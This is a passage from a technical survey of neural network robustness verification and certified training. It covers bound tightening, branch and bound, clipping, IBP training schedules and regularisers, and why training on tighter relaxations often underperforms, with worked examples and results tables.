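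Better bounds on a neuron's input also improve its relaxation. *DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies this for sigmoid and similar activations, where there are many ways to choose the bounding lines. In a small example with two hidden layers, the true range of one output is [0.127, 0.392], but linear relaxation gives [0.039, 0.495], which is 72% wider. This is partly because the lines must be valid over a computed interval that is wider than the neuron's true input interval. DualApp estimates the true interval by sampling or gradient descent and chooses lines that are tight over that estimate. The lines remain valid over the full computed interval, so the bounds are sound even if the estimate is wrong.

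For ReLU networks, a different correction can reduce the example's upper bound to less than 0.6. Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, point out that a sum of bounding lines can lie strictly above the function everywhere, even if each line touches its own ReLU. One of their examples is the two-neuron network with b = 0 and inputs in [−1, 1]. With inputs in [−0.2, 0.2], the bound x₁ + 0.4 exceeds y by at least 0.2 at every input, so x₁ + 0.2 is also a valid upper bound. Its maximum, 0.4, is the exact maximum of y.

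Their method, DeepMIP, uses a mixed-integer programming solver to find this smallest gap for each layer during back-substitution. MiniMIP, a version that needs less computation, solves the problem only for the first hidden layer. They tested MiniMIP on four fully connected MNIST networks with five or eight hidden layers, using the first 1,000 test images. The radius was 0.026 for the two narrower networks and 0.015 for the two wider ones. The table shows how many images each method proved robust. PRIMA relaxes several neurons jointly.

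| Hidden layers × width | α-CROWN | PRIMA | MiniMIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 207 | 504 | 581 |
| 8 × 100 | 223 | 427 | 463 |
| 5 × 200 | 349 | 652 | 709 |
| 8 × 200 | 308 | 600 | 625 |
| Total | 1,087 | 2,183 | 2,378 |

MiniMIP took about 5.6 times as long as α-CROWN and 2.5 times as long as PRIMA. Zelazny and colleagues built it on top of their own α-CROWN implementation, so the correction accounts for the difference between the MiniMIP and α-CROWN columns. They compared only the bounds, without branch and bound, and ran everything on CPUs, so the results don't show whether the correction is a better use of time than splitting.

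Another option is to replace the lines with curves. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi and Yamamoto, 2022) encloses each ReLU between Bernstein polynomials, whose coefficients directly give a lower and an upper bound on their range. The polynomial of degree 1 is the usual upper line, and higher degrees follow the ReLU more closely. In the two-neuron network with b = 0, degree 2 gives y ≤ 1.25((x₁ + 0.4)² + x₂²), which is at most 0.5.

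Fatnassi and Yamamoto compared the volume between the lower and upper bounds on six neural network controllers with two to four inputs. Their method's volume was 1.1 to 1.6 times smaller than with symbolic intervals. Compared with α-CROWN, it was up to 2.7 times smaller on five controllers and about 11% larger on the sixth. These gains are much smaller than those in their abstract, which describes the bounds as orders of magnitude tighter than those of other verifiers. The method can't handle images, because it stores each polynomial as an array with one dimension per input. Even at degree 1, an MNIST image with 784 pixels would need 2⁷⁸⁴ coefficients.

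### Splitting the input

A verifier can divide the input box and bound each piece separately instead of improving the bounding method. The property holds if it holds on every piece. In the two-neuron network with b = 0, on the half where x₂ lies in [0, 0.2], the inputs to the two ReLUs lie in [−0.2, 0.4] and [−0.4, 0.2], so IBP gives y ≤ 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry. Splitting x₁ at zero doesn't help because both ReLU inputs can still reach 0.4 on the half where x₁ is positive, so IBP gives 0.8 again.

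Splitting the range of x₂ into k equal pieces gives an IBP bound of 0.4 + 0.4/k, so halving the error takes twice as many pieces. The number of pieces grows much faster when many inputs matter, since halving the range of each of d inputs creates 2^d boxes. That is 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, but 2³⁰⁷² for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

The best input to split also depends on the bounding method. Kern and colleagues score an input by the width of its interval multiplied by the size of its coefficients in the symbolic bounds of the unstable neurons, and split the input with the highest score. In the two-neuron network, x₁ and x₂ get the same score. Equal scores would be misleading for IBP but are right for linear relaxation, where splitting either input at zero lowers the bound from 0.6 to 0.533. On ACAS Xu, the scoring rule cut the total time from 346 to 53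 seconds.

With CROWN-style relaxations, a smaller box can produce looser output bounds than its parent, because the new intervals may switch a neuron's lower slope between 0 and 1. Kern and colleagues therefore keep the parent's bound for any neuron where it is tighter. This is sound because the smaller box lies inside the parent.

### Branch and bound on unstable neurons

For images, verifiers usually split on neurons instead of inputs. Each resulting case fixes a neuron as active or inactive, which makes the neuron linear, so it no longer needs a relaxation.

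Suppose we want to prove that y stays below 0.5 in the two-neuron network with b = 0. If h₁ is inactive, y = h₂, which is at most 0.4. If h₁ is active, relaxing h₂ gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.2, which can still reach 0.6, so we have to split h₂ as well. With both neurons active, y = 2x₁, and with only h₁ active, y = x₁ + x₂. Neither exceeds 0.4, so these three cases complete the proof. Splitting h₁ alone would not have improved the overall bound, which is why verifiers need good rules for choosing which neurons to split.

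Each case also restricts the inputs. If h₁ is active, for example, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The inputs that satisfy this constraint don't form a box, so plain interval arithmetic can't use it directly. β-CROWN includes such a constraint by adding a multiple of it to the bound. Suppose we want a lower bound on a·x + c over a box, for inputs that satisfy g·x + h ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the minimum of (a + βg)·x + c + βh over the box is a valid lower bound, because the added term is never positive where the constraint holds. The verifier can then adjust β to make the bound as high as possible.

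Verifiers apply these constraints mainly to the final output. Recomputing the bounds of every hidden neuron after each split would take too long, so verifiers normally compute those bounds once at the start and reuse them. The relaxations deep in the search therefore still use intervals computed over the full input box.

### Clipping and the α,β-CROWN verifier

*Clip-and-Verify*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, reduces this problem by using each constraint to tighten the input box or the hidden neurons' bounds directly. The constraints come from neuron splits or from the output bound itself. For example, the bound y ≤ x₁ + 0.4 already proves that y stays below 0.5 for every input with x₁ < 0.1. Only the inputs with x₁ between 0.1 and 0.2 remain, which are a quarter of the original box. In this smaller box, the ReLU inputs lie in [−0.1, 0.4] and the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.08.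 This gives y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.16, which is at most 0.48, so the claim is proved without any splitting.

Shrinking the box in this way is called relaxed clipping. For a single constraint, a formula gives the new limits in time proportional to the number of inputs. Complete clipping is more precise but takes more computation. It keeps the exact constraint instead of a box around it, and finds the best β for each selected neuron by sorting the points at which coefficients change sign. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and had similar accuracy.

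On a benchmark on the stability of neural network controllers, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The time fell much less, from 115 to 84 seconds, because each subproblem took longer. On a set of networks used in computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping with a better order of steps cut the time there to 1,166 seconds. On two very hard problems, both involving quadrotor controllers, the verifier failed to finish in three days without clipping but finished in 22 and 29 hours with complete clipping.

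The improvements on image classifiers are smaller. The next table gives the number of images that each method verified, and its last column gives an upper limit on that number for any verifier. BICCOS adds extra constraints, called cutting planes, to branch and bound.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
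| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

α,β-CROWN includes all of these techniques. It combines linear relaxation, optimised slopes, branch and bound, cutting planes and clipping, and runs mostly on GPUs. For smaller networks, it can also pass tight hidden-layer bounds to a mixed-integer solver. It ranked first of seven tools in the field's annual competition in 2025, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

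A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. Speed mattered only for meeting the time limits. The score therefore measures how many problems a tool can solve, not how tight its bounds are. The 25 benchmarks also included aircraft control, power systems and text classification, so a tool with a high overall rank may not be the best one for a particular image classifier.

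### Where intervals are still the right tool

Intervals remain useful inside these verifiers. For the first linear layer, IBP gives the exact range of each neuron, so a method that uses more computation can't tighten these bounds. In later layers, IBP is still a quick first test for stable neurons.

The last step of linear relaxation is itself an interval computation, which finds the range of a linear function over the input box. Repeating this step takes little time when the box shrinks. *Clip-and-Verify* gives the example of a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons. Propagating all the bounds again can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while evaluating the stored linear functions on the smaller box takes 0.3 seconds.

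IBP can also suffice as the main bounding method when the boxes are small or when training has already made the intervals tight enough, as with the CC-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For such a network, it is sensible to run IBP first and use a complete verifier only for the images that remain undecided.

### Why ordinarily trained networks often stay out of reach

None of this makes it practical to verify most networks trained only for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of CROWN with Fast-Lin included a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, for which they mention no robustness training. CROWN certified an average radius of 0.00169, or 0.43/255. This is less than half of one brightness step and far below the common test radius of 2/255, even though each test had to rule out only one randomly chosen wrong class. Better relaxations have appeared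 since 2018, but they face the same difficulty. Ordinary training does nothing to keep the bounds tight, so many neurons are unstable and the errors compound from layer to layer.

Branch and bound can handle only a limited number of unstable neurons. On the controller benchmark, the verifier without clipping processed about 1.2 million subproblems per second, roughly as many as splitting 20 neurons completely would produce. At that rate, splitting 40 neurons completely would take about ten days. A verifier often finishes well before it has split every neuron, but each subproblem takes longer on a large image classifier than on a small controller.

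The designers of the competition's image benchmarks adapt networks heavily to make verification feasible. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN bounds. The two vision transformers, image models built on the attention mechanism, have only two or three layers, about 70,000 parameters and a clean accuracy of about 60%. The designers trained them mainly on PGD attacks, replaced one type of normalisation with another and set the test radius to only 1/255. They also removed the images that a simple CROWN-like method could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, *Clip-and-Verify* raised the share of verified cases from 59% to 61%, out of a possible 100%. For the remaining 39%, neither an attack nor the verifier could settle whether the network was robust.

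## Training a network on its own interval bounds

If the weights can still change, training can tighten the bounds. IBP computes the bounds with matrix products, absolute values and ReLUs, so backpropagation can compute their gradients with respect to the weights, as it does for the network's output. IBP training includes the bounds in the loss, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve them.

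### The verified loss

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. For an image with correct class t it is

L_clean = ln(1 + Σ_{i≠t} exp(y_i − y_t))

This is close to zero when y_t is far above every other logit, and ln 10 ≈ 2.3 when ten logits are equal. The verified loss replaces each difference y_i − y_t with its IBP upper bound u_i:

L_ver = ln(1 + Σ_{i≠t} exp(u_i))

The loss grows with every difference, so L_ver is at least as large as the loss at any image in the box. The adversarial loss uses only one image from the box, found by PGD, so the true worst-case loss lies between the adversarial loss and L_ver. When ε = 0, the box is a single image and L_ver equals the clean loss. When L_ver is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, every u_i is negative, so IBP certifies the image.

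Gowal and colleagues train on a weighted sum of the two losses:

L = κ·L_clean + (1 − κ)·L_ver

They fold the logit differences into the last layer, as in verification. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.4, training with both folding and the cross-entropy loss certified 5.15 percentage points more images than training without folding and with a softplus loss on each difference.

IBP adds a modest amount of computation to training. On the same small architecture, one epoch (a full pass through the training images) took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with training on seven-step PGD attacks, and two minutes with a method based on linear relaxation.

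### The schedule for κ and ε

Training on the full box from the start does not work. Gowal and colleagues tried this on MNIST at ε = 0.4, and no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy. A network that always predicts "one" also scores 11.35%, because 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones.

The width of the bounds in an untrained network explains this failure. The radius of each logit difference is far larger than the difference itself, so almost all of the verified loss comes from the radius. The easiest way to reduce the loss is to make the output independent of the image. A constant output has a radius of zero and a loss of about ln 10, far below the starting value. Training can get stuck there. With a small ε, the radius is small too, so the network can first learn to tell the classes apart.

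Gowal and colleagues therefore train in three phases:

1. **Warm-up.** ε = 0 and κ = 1, so the network trains on the clean loss alone.
2. **Ramp-up.** ε rises linearly from 0 to its target, while κ falls linearly from 1 to its final value.
3. **Final phase.** Both stay constant until training ends.

On CIFAR-10, these phases took 5,000, 50,000 and 45,000 steps, or 3,200 epochs in total. On MNIST they took 2,000, 10,000 and 48,000 steps, or 100 epochs. Gowal and colleagues tried final κ values of 0 and 0.5 and kept the better result. A final value of 0.5 keeps half the weight on clean images. The target ε can also exceed the test radius. It was 10% larger on CIFAR-10, and the best MNIST network for a test radius of 0.3 was trained with a target of 0.4.

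Some papers also use "warmup" for the ramp-up. Later methods mostly kept κ fixed and used at most one warm-up epoch. But in 2026 Kaulen and colleagues tuned both again, along with the other settings, and often improved on published results.

The next table shows the accuracies Gowal and colleagues obtained. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced here to 64 × 64 pixels. The certified accuracies come from a mixed-integer solver, except on ImageNet, where they come from IBP alone.

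| Data and ε | Clean, standard training | Clean, IBP training | Certified, IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.35% | 98.94% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.35% | 98.34% | 91.95% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 94.87% | 85.18% | 62.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.34% | 70.16% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.34% | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 51.16% | 15.96% | 6.13% |

The best earlier certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was 80.68%, so simple intervals beat methods with much tighter bounds. The exception was CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where a linear relaxation method by Wong and colleagues had reached 53.89%. The table also shows that IBP training lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point or less on MNIST, but by 34 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

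### Exploding bounds and inactive neurons

IBP training is slow, even though each step is fast, because the ramp-up lasts hundreds of epochs. Shi and colleagues found two problems that made such long ramp-ups necessary.

One problem with training a network on its own interval bounds is that the bounds explode at the start, because boxes grow wider from layer to layer under the usual initialisations. The problem can be detected during the first few epochs from the ratio of the average width in the last layer to that of the input box. In a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the logarithm of this ratio was still 16.29 after one epoch with a standard initialisation, compared with 11.56 with the one that Shi and colleagues designed. Starting with even wider boxes reduces certified accuracy. With uniformly distributed weights, Kaiming initialisation, another common choice, widens boxes about 2.45 times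 as much per layer as Xavier initialisation, and it lowered certified accuracy at 8/255 from 32.99% to 31.93%.

The other problem is that most ReLUs become inactive. A neuron whose upper bound is at or below zero before activation has the interval [0, 0] afterwards, so it adds no width to later layers, while an active neuron passes on its full width. Pushing neurons below zero is therefore an easy way to reduce the verified loss. In the two-neuron network, b = −0.4 makes both neurons inactive and the IBP interval for y exact, but y is then 0 for every input in the box. Inactive neurons also pass back no gradient, so they may never become active again.

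At the start of training almost all neurons are unstable, and most then become either active or inactive. Without batch normalisation, 90.57% of the neurons in the seven-layer network became inactive and only 7.37% became active. The imbalance was worse with a shorter ramp-up. A low share of unstable neurons is therefore not always a good sign, since much of the network may be unused.

### The remedies

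The first remedy is an initialisation that keeps the average box width constant. Shi and colleagues draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √(2π)/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The average absolute weight is then 2/n, so each layer multiplies the average width by (n/2)·(2/n) = 1.

These weights are so small that they shrink the signal as well as the bounds. Each layer multiplies the variance of the clean values by about π/n. For a 3 × 3 convolution with 128 input channels, n is 1,152, so the typical size of the values falls by a factor of 19 per layer. Rescaling the weights does not change propagation tightness.

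The second remedy, batch normalisation, restores the size of the signal. For each neuron or channel, it subtracts the mean over the current batch of training images, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Shi and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation from the unperturbed images. The normalisation is then a linear layer with fixed coefficients, which IBP can apply to the bounds.

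Centring the values around zero keeps more neurons active. With batch normalisation, the share of inactive neurons fell from 90.57% to 75.90%, and the share of active ones rose to 21.30%. Centring alone left 84.73% inactive, and rescaling alone left 80.40%. Earlier networks for certified training lacked normalisation in some or all layers.

Mao and colleagues found in *CTBENCH* that some published code incorrectly computed a separate mean and standard deviation for each part of a batch when it split the batch to save memory. These statistics are less reliable than those of the full batch, which *CTBENCH* computes once and uses instead.

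Finally, Shi and colleagues add two regularisers, which are penalty terms in the loss, while ε is rising. The first penalises layers whose boxes are much wider than the input box. Let d₀ be the average width of the input box, dᵢ the average width before activation in hidden layer i, and m the number of hidden layers. With a tolerance ρ, which they set to 0.5, the penalty is

L_width = (1/(ρm)) Σᵢ ReLU(ρ − d₀/dᵢ)

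A layer adds nothing to the penalty while its boxes are at most 1/ρ = 2 times as wide as the input box. As the boxes grow beyond that, the layer's contribution approaches 1/m, so the total penalty stays below 1.

The second regulariser balances active and inactive neurons. Let c be the centre of a neuron's interval before activation. For each layer, define two ratios:

- Aᵢ is the sum of c over the active neurons, divided by the sum of −c over the inactive ones.
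- Vᵢ is the sum of (c − mean)² over the active neurons, divided by the same sum over the inactive ones, where the mean is taken over the whole layer.

Both ratios equal 1 when the two groups contribute equally to the layer's mean and variance. The penalty is

L_relu = (1/(ρm)) Σᵢ [ReLU(ρ − min(Aᵢ, 1/Aᵢ)) + ReLU(ρ − min(Vᵢ, 1/Vᵢ))]

For example, suppose a network has a single hidden layer with one active neuron centred at 0.5 and three inactive ones centred at −1. Then A = 0.5/3 = 1/6 and V = 3. The two terms are 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and dividing their sum by ρ gives a penalty of 1. The regulariser applies only when there is at least one active and one inactive neuron, because otherwise the ratios would be zero or undefined.

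The training loss is L_ver + μ(L_width + L_relu), with μ = μ₀(1 − ε/ε_target). The penalties fade out as ε rises, and the final phase uses only the verified loss. Shi and colleagues used μ₀ = 0.5 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for TinyImageNet.

They also tested the remedies separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 160 epochs of training. The accuracies are averages over five runs, and IBP alone provides the certificates.

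| Batch normalisation | New initialisation | Regularisers | Clean | Certified by IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| Convolutional layers only | No | No | 42.79% | 30.79% |
| Every layer | No | No | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| Every layer | Yes | No | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| Every layer | No | Both | 47.55% | 33.66% |
| Every layer | Yes | Both | 48.28% | 34.42% |

Batch normalisation brings the largest gain, but only when it includes the hidden fully connected layer. The initialisation doesn't help by itself, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the shrunken signal hampers early training. It does help when combined with the regularisers. The regularisers need batch normalisation, because without it training can reduce L_width just by shrinking all the network's values.

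Shi and colleagues report their main results as verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 65.03% at 8/255 after 160 epochs (one of warm-up, 80 of ramp-up and 79 at the full radius). The best comparable earlier result was 66.62%, after 2,000 epochs. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, they reached 82.36% in 80 epochs, compared with an earlier 84.14% in 800 epochs. The CIFAR-10 run took about 2.6 hours on one GPU, roughly a seventeenth of the estimated GPU time for Gowal and colleagues' schedule. These 2021 figures are no longer the best, but the techniques became standard, and every IBP-based method in *CTBENCH* uses them.

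### Why training on loose bounds makes them tighter

The upper bound on a logit difference is its centre plus its radius, so training can reduce the verified loss by lowering either. Paths whose contributions cancel in the network's output still add to the IBP radius, so removing them reduces the loss without changing the network's predictions.

The two-neuron network shows this. Give x₂ a weight of p in the first neuron and −q in the second, and start from p = q = 1 with b = 1. Both neurons are active, so

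y = 2x₁ + (p − q)x₂ + 2

The IBP radius of y is 0.2(2 + p + q). The function depends on p and q only through p − q, so lowering both by the same amount leaves it unchanged. As p + q falls from 2 to 0, the radius falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the tightness, 2/(2 + p + q), rises from 0.5 to 1. The clean and adversarial losses depend only on the function, so they stay constant as p and q fall together. A loss that increases with the IBP upper bound on y decreases, and gradient descent on it lowers p and q at the same rate.

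Gowal and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on 13 points in a square, and compared the IBP box around the outputs with the outputs for inputs sampled densely from the input box. The IBP box was very loose at first and fitted the outputs more closely as training progressed.

For networks made only of linear layers, Mao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently small gradient descent step on the extra loss caused by the box does not, to first order, reduce tightness. This extra loss is the average verified loss minus the average clean loss. The assumptions involve the matrices that multiply the input radius, which are E = |W_L⋯W₁| for the exact box and B = |W_L|⋯|W₁| for IBP.

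- No input coordinate exceeds 1 in absolute value.
- All entries of B are positive, and E = τB for a single positive number τ, so every pair of input and output has the same tightness. This also holds for nearby weights, and τ, E and B vary smoothly with them.
- Each entry of E is much less sensitive to the weights than the matching entry of B. Sensitivity here is the length of the entry's gradient divided by the entry itself. It is enough if the sensitivity of E is at most 1/(1 + 4M) times that of B, where M is the largest row sum of E.

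These assumptions are strong, and the two-neuron network violates the second because its tightness is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The third cannot hold in any network with two linear layers whose parameters are the weights themselves. In such a network, each entry of E or B combines products of two weights, and its derivative with respect to one weight is, up to sign, the other weight in the product. The gradients for E and B therefore have the same length. Since an entry of E is never larger than the matching entry of B, its sensitivity is never smaller. The theorem can therefore apply only to deeper networks.

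It also leaves out the clean loss, which is part of the verified loss and may loosen the bounds. The Lean proof shows that the assumptions imply the conclusion, but not that real networks satisfy them. The measurements below are better evidence that IBP training tightens bounds in practice.

### What near-exact bounds cost

Mao and colleagues compared five training methods (PGD, COLT, IBP-R, SABR and IBP) on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. COLT trains layer by layer with zonotopes. IBP-R trains mainly on attacks and uses IBP bounds as a weak penalty. SABR applies IBP to a smaller box inside the full one. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers. A complete verifier certified the SABR and IBP networks, and there are no certified figures for PGD.

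| Method | ε | Tightness τ | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
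| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as the bounds get tighter. At 2/255, the IBP network has by far the tightest bounds but the lowest certified accuracy. IBP-R certifies 10.7 percentage points more images, even though its IBP boxes are about 30 times too wide. At 8/255, the two methods with the tightest bounds, IBP and SABR, certify the most images. SABR's clean accuracy is six points higher than IBP's, so IBP's extra tightness seems to bring no benefit there either.

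The same pattern appeared when Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer network at many radii between 0.00001 and 0.05. IBP training raised tightness with the radius, up to 0.98, while PGD training hardly changed it. For radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255), the constraints that make the bounds tight reduced both certified and clean accuracy. From 0.01 (about 2.6/255), the tighter bounds raised certified accuracy.

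Training for tight bounds reduces accuracy because paths that cancel for one image may be needed for another. In the two-neuron network with b = 1, removing the weights on x₂ did not change the output because both neurons were always active. With b = 0, removing them changes the function. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.2, the original network outputs 0.2, but without those weights it outputs 0 and no longer depends on x₂. In real networks, Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters had far fewer non-zero weights after IBP training than after standard training, which is a related sign of lost capacity.

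At small radii much of this sacrifice is unnecessary, because a complete verifier can often prove robustness even when the intervals are loose. Better tuning narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In *CTBENCH*, a larger IBP-trained network reached a certified accuracy of 55.99% at 2/255, still 7.6 points below SABR.

High tightness is more useful when IBP has to provide the certificates alone, for example when there is no time to run a complete verifier. At 2/255, IBP alone certified 52.85% of CIFAR-10 test images for Shi and colleagues' network, but none for the CC-IBP network discussed earlier.

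## Whether to train on tighter bounds instead

IBP training tightens intervals partly by removing paths that would cancel in the network's output, which reduces accuracy. Training with a more precise bounding method has often produced worse networks, even though such a method accounts for much of this cancellation and so should leave the network freer to fit the data. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks on five kinds of bounds and certified each network with the bounds used to train it.

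| Training bounds | Tightness | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

Tightness here means the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε for one ordinarily trained MNIST network, rather than τ. A larger area means tighter bounds. hBox carries exact linear formulas through stable neurons but replaces each unstable neuron with its interval. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output.

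### What a perfect optimiser would do

If one method's bounds are never looser than another's, it certifies every image the other does on any given network. The highest certified accuracy it can reach is therefore at least as high. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem, and it applies to hBox, whose bounds are never looser than IBP's. Yet training with hBox on MNIST reached only 83.7% certified accuracy. Better weights for hBox exist, because the IBP-trained network would reach at least 86.8% if hBox certified it.

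The theorem doesn't cover CROWN or zonotopes, because neither is always tighter than IBP. On networks trained with IBP, the usual order of tightness reverses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested such networks in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. On a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, IBP certified 26.66% of the images, CROWN 17.32%, and CAP, a relaxation with parallel lines by Wong and colleagues, 8.56%. For an MNIST network at 0.4, the figures were 83.24%, 0.43% and 0.02%. Training adapts a network to the bounds in its loss, so tightness measured on an ordinary network doesn't reliably predict tightness after training.

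### Jumps, uneven slopes and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the poor results to the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. One problem is that the loss can be discontinuous. In their example, a neuron with a single weight w computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x in [−1, 1]. CROWN chooses the lower line for the ReLU by comparing the bounds on its input, w − 1 and w + 1. For w between −1 and 0 it uses the flat line, which gives a lower bound of 1 on the output. For w between 0 and 1 it uses the line with slope 1, which gives a lower bound of w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero. IBP gives the exact minimum, 1, on both sides.

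A gradient contains no information about such a jump. Gradient descent on this quantity from w = 0.5 moves w towards 0. Once a step takes w below zero, the value jumps to 1 and the slope is zero, so training gets stuck. hBox bounds also jump, at the point where an unstable neuron becomes always active. IBP and zonotope bounds are continuous.

*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee et al., 2021) focuses on smoothness, meaning how much the loss and its gradient change from one training step to the next. A linear relaxation bounds the output by a linear function g·x + b of the input. For a network that computes v·ReLU(wx) with v > 0, the upper bound has g = a·v·w, where a is the slope of the line above the ReLU. A small change in v or w changes g, and with it the input at which the bound is worst. IBP bounds each ReLU with flat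 lines, so a = 0 and g is zero for any weights.

Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on the change in the loss gradient between two sets of weights. Two of its three terms depend on g and vanish for IBP. This only suggests that IBP has a smoother loss, since a higher upper limit doesn't imply a rougher loss, and the proof assumes that b varies smoothly. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theorem's assumptions don't hold for hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP because these are discontinuous. The measurements are more convincing. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CAP and CROWN-IBP started with lower losses than IBP (0.85 and 1.20 against 1.64), but their losses varied far more along the gradient direction, and both ended with more errors.

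The remaining property is sensitivity, which Jovanović and colleagues define as the degree of the bounds as functions of a change δ in the first layer's weights. Take a neuron that computes (1 + δ)x + 0.5 for x in [−1, 1]. Its IBP upper bound after the ReLU is 1.5 + δ, which is linear in δ. The upper line of a linear relaxation crosses zero at height

(1.5 + δ)(0.5 + δ)/(2 + 2δ)

which is a ratio of polynomials. Later layers combine and multiply such ratios, so the degree grows quickly. For a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula for CROWN and zonotopes gives a degree of up to 18 million, while IBP stays at 1. The first figure is a worst case, but functions of high degree can have many local minima where training gets stuck.

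The most direct test of how discontinuity affects training compared two ways of deliberately loosening IBP. One widened every interval by a fixed amount at each end before each ReLU. The other widened it by an amount that jumped as the bounds changed but never exceeded the fixed amount, so its bounds were always tighter. With a maximum widening of 2, the continuous version certified 73.4% of MNIST images. The tighter version certified 78.3% when it had few jumps, so the benefit of tightness outweighed the harm from the jumps, but it certified only 68.0% with 100 times as many jumps and 24.9% with 300 times as many.

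Removing the flaws from existing relaxations proved difficult. For example, keeping the slope of CROWN's lower line at 1 removes the jump at w = 0, but it loosens the bounds and creates another jump where a neuron becomes inactive. Jovanović and colleagues tried many such changes on two MNIST networks, and none beat IBP.

### Tighter bounds at small radii

The paradox depends on the radius. Lee and colleagues trained a shallow CIFAR-10 network with several methods and certified each trained network with the bounds of the method that trained it. The table converts their verified errors to certified accuracies. CROWN-IBP here uses its tight output bound throughout training.

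| ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CAP | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% | 22.13% |

Both tighter relaxations beat IBP by more than five points at 2/255, but IBP beats both at the larger radii. Part of the lead at 2/255 may come from the certification method, since a stronger verifier could certify more of the IBP network's images.

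Lee and colleagues' own method also uses IBP in the hidden layers, but it takes one gradient step to choose slopes for the lower lines that tighten the final bound. This step tends to set slopes to zero, which also makes the loss smoother. The method beats IBP at every radius in the table, as one would expect if both tightness and smoothness matter.

### CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP was designed to make training on tight bounds practical. It uses IBP to bound the hidden neurons, which avoids CROWN's backward passes for them. Only the logit differences, of which there are nine in a ten-class problem, still need a backward pass, so the computation grows only linearly with depth.

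The training loss uses a mixture of two upper bounds on each logit difference:

u = (1 − β)·u_IBP + β·u_CROWN-IBP

Both bounds are sound, so any mixture with β between 0 and 1 is sound too. In the usual schedule, β falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises, so training relies on the tighter bound early, when the intervals are loosest, and uses only IBP by the time ε reaches its target.

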